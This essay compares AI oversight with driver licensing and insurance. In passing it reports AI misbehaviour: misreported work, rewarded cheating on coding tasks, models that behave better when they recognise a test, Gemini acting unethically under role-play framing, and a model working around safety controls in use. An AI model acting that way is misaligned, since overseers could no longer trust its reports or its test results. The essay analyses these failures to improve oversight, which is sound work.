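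In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) doubt that insurers would check AI systems. In 2012 American officials hoped that cyber insurers would spread good security by offering discounts for it, but most insurers sent customers questionnaires and set premiums by revenue and industry. A surge in ransomware (attacks that lock a victim's files until it pays) then surprised insurers. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurance to develop the same way, because the loss data are poor and careful technical checks are expensive. They want laws that require audits and incident reports.

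Weil replies that an insurer can sell coverage without precise data if it is willing to commit to a price. It can charge more for systems that are hard to assess, which gives developers a reason to be open about them. Trout and colleagues add that cyber insurers now offer discounts of up to 25% for excellent security. They also cite a German survey in which insured businesses' cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years, compared with 250% across the economy. But businesses that buy insurance may have been more careful to begin with.

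Insurers could also pool their data, as Trout and colleagues say malpractice insurers and American anaesthesiologists have done. They studied claims together and worked out safer practices, and the insurers cut premiums by 15–25% for doctors who adopted them. Anaesthesia deaths fell from one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s. Better equipment surely helped, so the discounts don't explain the whole drop. Still, rewarding safer practice suits AI better than rewarding a clean record, because the insurer doesn't have to wait for each company to build up a record.

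Better data would not settle who owes the victim. A liability insurer pays only if its customer is legally responsible, and Rosanes, in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, describes how a business may blame the developer while the developer blames the business's settings. Some cases are simple, such as when a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible after its chatbot misled a passenger. For catastrophes, the Future of Life Institute (2026) proposes making developers liable without proof of a defect and barring the defence that a model "acted on its own". This would make the risk easier for insurers to price, but it would not change most everyday disputes.

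The largest harms are the hardest to insure. Weil puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion and accepts that no private insurer could cover an AI disaster on that scale. He also concedes that such risks would hardly affect premiums, since an insurer has no reason to charge for losses beyond those that would bankrupt it.

Under America's Price-Anderson Act, private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of a nuclear accident, the nuclear industry shares the next $13 billion or so, and the government takes responsibility beyond that. Weil suggests that frontier AI developers could share the cost of a disaster in the same way, which would give each a reason to care about its rivals' safety. But there are only a few such developers. If five split a $13 billion layer equally, each would owe $2.6 billion, perhaps just as the disaster was driving away their customers.

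A state backstop could cover more, but taxpayers would carry the risk and developers might take less care. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that this happened with federal support for terrorism insurance. They suggest the government demand security measures and premiums in return.

Weil argues that insurance would reduce extreme risks even without covering them, because ordinary precautions such as better containment reduce both ordinary and extreme risks. This is true of some precautions, but a developer could also lower its premium by reducing hallucinations, which cause many ordinary claims, without improving containment.

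### Have premiums changed any AI system?

No published evidence seems to show that an insurance premium has changed how anyone built or deployed an AI system. Rune Kvist of AIUC told Fortune (2025) that insurance "creates financial incentives to reduce the risk", but he was describing its intended effect. ElevenLabs may have added safeguards to qualify for its policy, or it might have added them anyway to reassure customers. The certificate alone can't show which explanation is right.

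Lemonade's discount could plausibly change behaviour sooner by encouraging Tesla owners to use Full Self-Driving more, but that would not change the system's design. Concern about AI errors has slowed some companies down. About 60% of business leaders in one survey that Trout and colleagues cite admitted to a deliberate delay, but the survey does not connect the delay to premiums.

Researchers could measure the effect of Quebec's premiums because the public insurer had recorded drivers' violations before and after it changed its prices. An AI insurer could run a similar test by counting each customer's failures for several months before it began charging for them.

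## Where AI systems differ from human licence holders

Licensing authorities assume that a driver is one person, so banning her removes one source of danger. They also assume that she will drive next month much as she did last month, and that she would rather keep her licence than lose it. All three assumptions may be false for an AI system. These differences matter whether short exams work for people because of later feedback or because of a shared background, since in either case someone has to correct the system after release.

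### Copies that share a fault

A driver who misreads a road sign endangers people only on her own journeys, and most other drivers read the sign correctly. Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, notes that this variation among human operators gives some protection against failure across a whole fleet, but makes it too slow and expensive to test every operator in depth. A single set of tests can cover a million copies of an AI system, but a fault in the system can affect every copy.

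Copies of a model share the same odds of failing at a task, but they needn't all fail at once. In *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), AI agents repeated the same tasks many times. One model did damage in three of 20 sets of runs, and in those three it did damage in 12, ten and four runs out of 16. An examiner who ran the task with four damaging runs just once would probably have seen nothing wrong. Even eight runs of a task without damage are compatible with a damage rate as high as 37%.

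Using models from several developers should reduce shared failures, but by less than if their errors were independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared wrong answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. The overlap was greater between models from the same company and between more accurate models, even when the more accurate models came from different companies.

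Some questions have a tempting wrong answer that would lead people to make the same mistake too. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, adjusted for this by estimating how tempting each wrong answer was from the other models' errors. They still found shared errors among 38 models. They also measured how similar two models' writing was, using a compression program that detects common patterns. On a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means complete agreement, the pairs with the most similar writing scored 0.17 for shared errors, and those with the least similar scored 0.09. A business that chooses a second model whose writing is unlike the first's might therefore roughly halve the above-chance overlap in errors, but not eliminate it.

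This weakens the common practice of having one AI check another. If a business asked two models every question and called in a person when they disagreed, it would miss 60% of the questions that both models got wrong on the first leaderboard. Kim and colleagues also found that a model judging less accurate models overrated them, because it marked the mistakes it shared with them as correct. Doctronic's second model, which reviews every conversation about a prescription, could have the same weakness if it resembles the first.

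There is some evidence that different AI products make the same errors in medicine. Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, gave seven AI products 32 real patient cases, mostly in orthopaedics. All seven failed 11 of the cases. On nine of the 11 multiple-choice cases, most of the products chose the same wrong option. Doctors had picked cases that they expected to mislead the AI, so these failure rates don't apply to ordinary patients, and human doctors might make some of the same mistakes.

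When one driver learns from a mistake, other drivers usually don't, whereas a correction to an AI system reaches every copy. OpenAI replaced a sycophantic GPT-4o update for every ChatGPT user in about a day. But a bad update can spread as quickly as a good one, so developers often try a new version on a few users first. If users make 10 million requests a day and the new version fails dangerously once in 100,000, a full release causes 100 failures a day and a release to 1% of users causes one. Somebody still has to recognise the failure, though, and OpenAI's small trial of the GPT-4o update did not reveal the sycophancy.

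### Records that belong to an old version

Drivers usually change slowly, through age, illness or habit, but an AI system can change overnight without its users knowing. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested whether models could apply rules that have chains of exceptions. On one set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 89.7% in March and 98.5% in April, under the same model name and with no announced update. The specific mistakes also changed. Chance may explain part of the difference, since models don't always give the same answer twice. An outside tester can't easily tell chance from a silent update, so a record kept under one model name may cover several systems.

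A newer version of an AI model can be worse than an older one in some ways. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes about 4,100 sessions in which another AI probed the model for bad behaviour. Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it had finished a task. But it was more likely than Claude Opus 5 to accept a user's unverifiable claim to be authorised to do something harmful. A business that switched from Opus 5 to get fewer false reports of finished work might be worse off because the new model accepts such claims more readily.

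Starting again with each version would be safest in principle, but Koopman and Wagner think developers of self-driving cars probably couldn't afford to repeat a full road-testing programme before every periodic update. Regulators therefore have to decide which changes matter:

| Rules | Changes that need fresh review | Changes that don't |
|---|---|---|
| California, robotaxis | New areas, road types or vehicle models, or a much higher top speed | A new version of the driving software |
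| FDA, medical devices | Changes that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | Changes made under a plan the FDA has already authorised |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Substantial modifications | Changes the maker planned and included in the first assessment |
| New York's A3356, a bill | Upgrades, including changes to how the system makes decisions | Minor changes and error corrections |

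The FDA's approach is the most developed. A device maker can submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its application. The plan describes the changes the maker expects to make, how it will test them, and what benefits and risks they bring. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again, as long as it follows the plan.

Such a plan suits a program that reads X-rays. Its maker might propose to retrain it on images from a new scanner and promise to release the new version only if it finds at least as many fractures as before. Such a plan suits a chatbot less well, because retraining can change its behaviour in unintended ways. For example, OpenAI would not have listed GPT-4o's increased flattery as a planned change. For a general-purpose model, the plan would need to include a broad set of tests that every update must pass, including tests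 for faults unrelated to the update's purpose.

A regulator could also ask for a direct comparison between versions. If Doctronic ran its old and new systems on 10,000 saved requests and they disagreed on 300, physicians could concentrate on those 300, because on the rest the new system makes the same decisions as the old one, which they had already checked. This works less well for a chatbot or a car, whose first response changes what happens next. It also doesn't show how the new system would handle patients unlike those in the saved requests.

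Software is easier to regulate than people in one respect. A developer can keep a version exactly as it was when the regulator approved it, whereas a surgeon's abilities change with age. But a version kept unchanged would also keep its faults.

### Who feels the penalty

Fines can work on an AI model only by prompting people to change it or stop using it, because they don't deter the model itself. Lohn lists penalties among the ways that safety-critical industries get reliable products, but those penalties fall on the organisation that supplied the product. In principle, a company should respond to penalties better than a driver does, because it has lawyers to explain the rules and staff to count violations.

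The penalty has to be large enough to change behaviour. Waymo received parking tickets in San Francisco almost twice as fast in 2026 as in 2025, though this may be because it had more cars there. At around $120 a ticket, the fines could easily have been cheaper than finding legal places to stop.

Larger fines may not deter much if companies don't expect to pay them. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion faces a maximum fine of €600 million under the EU's AI Act. Suppose delaying a release would avoid a violation but cost the developer €150 million. If it cared only about money, it would delay only if it thought the chance of the maximum fine was above 25%. No developer has yet paid such a fine, so companies have little reason to think the chance is that high. Losing permission to operate would usually cost far more than a fine, and bad publicity might too.

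A penalty also has to reach whoever can fix the fault. A clinic that uses another company's AI can change its settings, supervise it more closely or stop using it, but can't retrain it. Fining the clinic for a fault in the model would affect the developer only if enough clinics stopped using it. If the clinic was at fault because it ignored the developer's instructions, fining the developer would do little to fix that. When one company both develops and operates the system, as Waymo does, the regulator doesn't have to work out whether the developer or the operator was responsible.

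Retraining a model is closer to giving a driver a lesson than a fine, though it may look like punishment because it makes low-scoring behaviour less likely. A fine gives a driver a reason to behave differently, while retraining changes the behaviour itself, so it doesn't depend on the model wanting to avoid a penalty. Retraining can also work better than most lessons. On training tasks shared by several Claude models, Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 clearly misreported its own work in 0.59% of attempts and Mythos 5.1 in 0.18%. The models differ in many ways, so retraining may not explain the whole improvement.

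Retraining can only correct what the scoring detects, and it can reward the wrong thing. In one large group of coding tasks, Mythos 5.1 was rewarded for cheating in about 0.06% of attempts, and earlier Claude models were rewarded for it at least twice as often. Shen, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Regulatable AI Systems*, note that developers have several ways to correct a deployed model without retraining it from scratch, but these need more work, especially for systems with many interacting parts. A retrained model is also a new version, so a regulator who orders retraining still needs evidence that it worked and didn't introduce another fault.

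### Exams that the model recognises

Driving candidates know an examiner is watching, and many drive more carefully because of it. The exam still measures skill, since a candidate can't reverse around a corner without having learned how. Developers test a model's conduct as well as its skill, such as whether it deceives users or exceeds its instructions. The conduct results are useful only if the model behaves much the same way outside the test.

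Models increasingly recognise tests. The UK government's AI Security Institute asked two versions of Claude after each interaction whether it had been an evaluation. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports that the older version identified evaluations 12.5% of the time and the newer one 45.5%. Yet the rate at which the model mentioned being tested without being asked fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. A developer who counted only spontaneous mentions would have thought that recognition was becoming rarer.

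Researchers can also look inside a model for signs that it recognises a test. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* found that these signs grew stronger with size across 15 models, though even the largest was small by current standards. Such methods are not yet dependable. When Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to recognise tests without mentioning it in its reasoning, none of the methods they tried consistently detected this better than chance. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that different measures of recognition barely agree, so a single reported percentage may mean little.

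A model's behaviour can depend heavily on whether it recognises that it is being tested. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of whether models' values bias their answers, added a note to each prompt stating that the prompt was a test. This greatly reduced the bias in almost all the models that received the note. Without the note, most models had shown little sign of suspecting a test, so the original results may be sound.

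Google DeepMind researchers found that Gemini sometimes behaved worse after recognising that a situation was artificial. It acted unethically less often when its reasoning treated the situation as a safety test, but more often when its reasoning treated it as a puzzle or a role-play. The researchers had not shown that these beliefs caused the behaviour. Still, a test result may exaggerate the danger in real use as well as hide it.

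Suppose a model misbehaves 2% of the time in real use and in tests it doesn't recognise, but only 0.5% of the time in tests it recognises. If it recognises half of its tests, an examiner would measure a failure rate of 1.25%. If the next version recognises 90% of them, the measured rate nearly halves, to 0.65%, although the model behaves no better in real use.

Developers can try to make tests more realistic, but Anthropic acknowledges that flaws in its simulated computers can reveal to a model that it is being tested. Developers can also compare how often a model mentions being tested during safety tests and during ordinary use, as the developer of a model called Beam does. Beam's rates in the two settings were similar, except in one group of tests. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rightly adds that a model's silence is not evidence that it hasn't recognised a test.

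Exams are still useful. A model that solves a hard problem in a test has shown that it can. A low score is less informative, because the model might have held back. Anthropic looked for signs of this in 800 records from tests of dangerous abilities and generally found none.

Evidence from real use matters more for conduct. When Anthropic's staff used Mythos 5.1, monitoring found the model working around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of the responses checked. A random sample of 4,100 responses would have had at least a 66% chance of missing this behaviour. Monitoring can therefore make up for what an exam misses, provided that the first failures do little harm.

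### Failures that teach too late

Feedback after release works best when failures meet four conditions. They must be frequent enough for somebody to find a pattern, and visible to a person who can act. That person must be able to trace them to a particular system or licence holder. Society must also be able to bear the harm done before the correction.

| Failure | Frequent? | Visible? | Attributable? | Survivable? |
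|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic violation | Yes | If police or a camera sees it | Yes, by the number plate | Almost always |
| Wrong prescription | Only across many patients | Often not | The decision is, but the harm may not be | Usually |
| Bad chatbot advice | Probably | Seldom to anyone but the user | Often not | Usually |
| Catastrophic misuse | No | Perhaps only once the harm is done | Perhaps not | No |

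Traffic violations are easy to notice, so penalty points can work before a driver crashes. A wrong prescription is harder to notice, partly because it looks much like a right one. *ClinEdge*, by Sharma and colleagues, found that the AI products gave their failing answers fluently and without expressing doubt. A regulator could have physicians check a sample of decisions, as Utah plans to, and also link the decisions to hospital records. One patient may be severely harmed, but the regulator can stop the system before it harms thousands.

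A chatbot company can see that its model encouraged someone to stop taking a medicine, but it usually can't see what happened next. It could treat the encouragement as a near miss and count how often it occurs.

Near-miss reporting helps most when serious harm is rare but its causes show up often. Suppose a system causes a serious injury once in a million uses, and a near miss 300 times as often. Its developer can expect three near misses in 10,000 uses, but would need three million uses to expect three injuries. This only works if the near misses have the same causes as the injuries. A record of hard braking, for example, would not have revealed that Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes, the fault behind two of its recalls.

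People also need a reason to report. In the United States, pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a fine or suspension, unless there was an accident. An AI regulator could offer similar protection to developers who report a near miss quickly, but it should not protect those who keep reporting the same fault without fixing it.

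Catastrophic misuse, such as using a model to help make a biological weapon, fails all four conditions. It has near misses of a kind, since a developer can count the dangerous requests its safeguards block and pay testers to look for ways around the safeguards. Both are worth doing, but the count misses any request that gets through unnoticed, and one such request might be enough to cause a catastrophe. If the model has open weights, the developer may see no requests at all.

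Other industries already make this distinction. Lohn observes that regulators have allowed self-driving cars on limited roads to see how they perform, but that this approach suits nuclear power less well because a single failure could do so much damage. The nuclear industry instead estimates the chance of an accident before a plant starts up, by working out which parts would have to fail together to cause one. Aviation sets a limit of about one failure in a billion hours for the most critical functions. By the rule of three, a thousand aircraft would have to fly day and night for more than 340 years without a failure to show that they meet this limit, so certifiers also have to rely on how the system was designed and built.

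The same reasoning is harder to apply to AI safeguards. Suppose someone seeking dangerous help must get past the model's refusal, a filter on its answers and a review of the account, each of which fails once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, all three fail once in a million attempts. But a request that gets past one may get past the others if similar models run all three, and the true rate could be close to one in 100. An attacker can also keep trying and tell others what worked.

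Developers rely on judgement and restricted access. Before releasing Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. It added safeguards to the public version and offered a less restricted version only to vetted users. These steps provided assurance before release, but the company that wanted to sell the model also decided how much assurance was enough.
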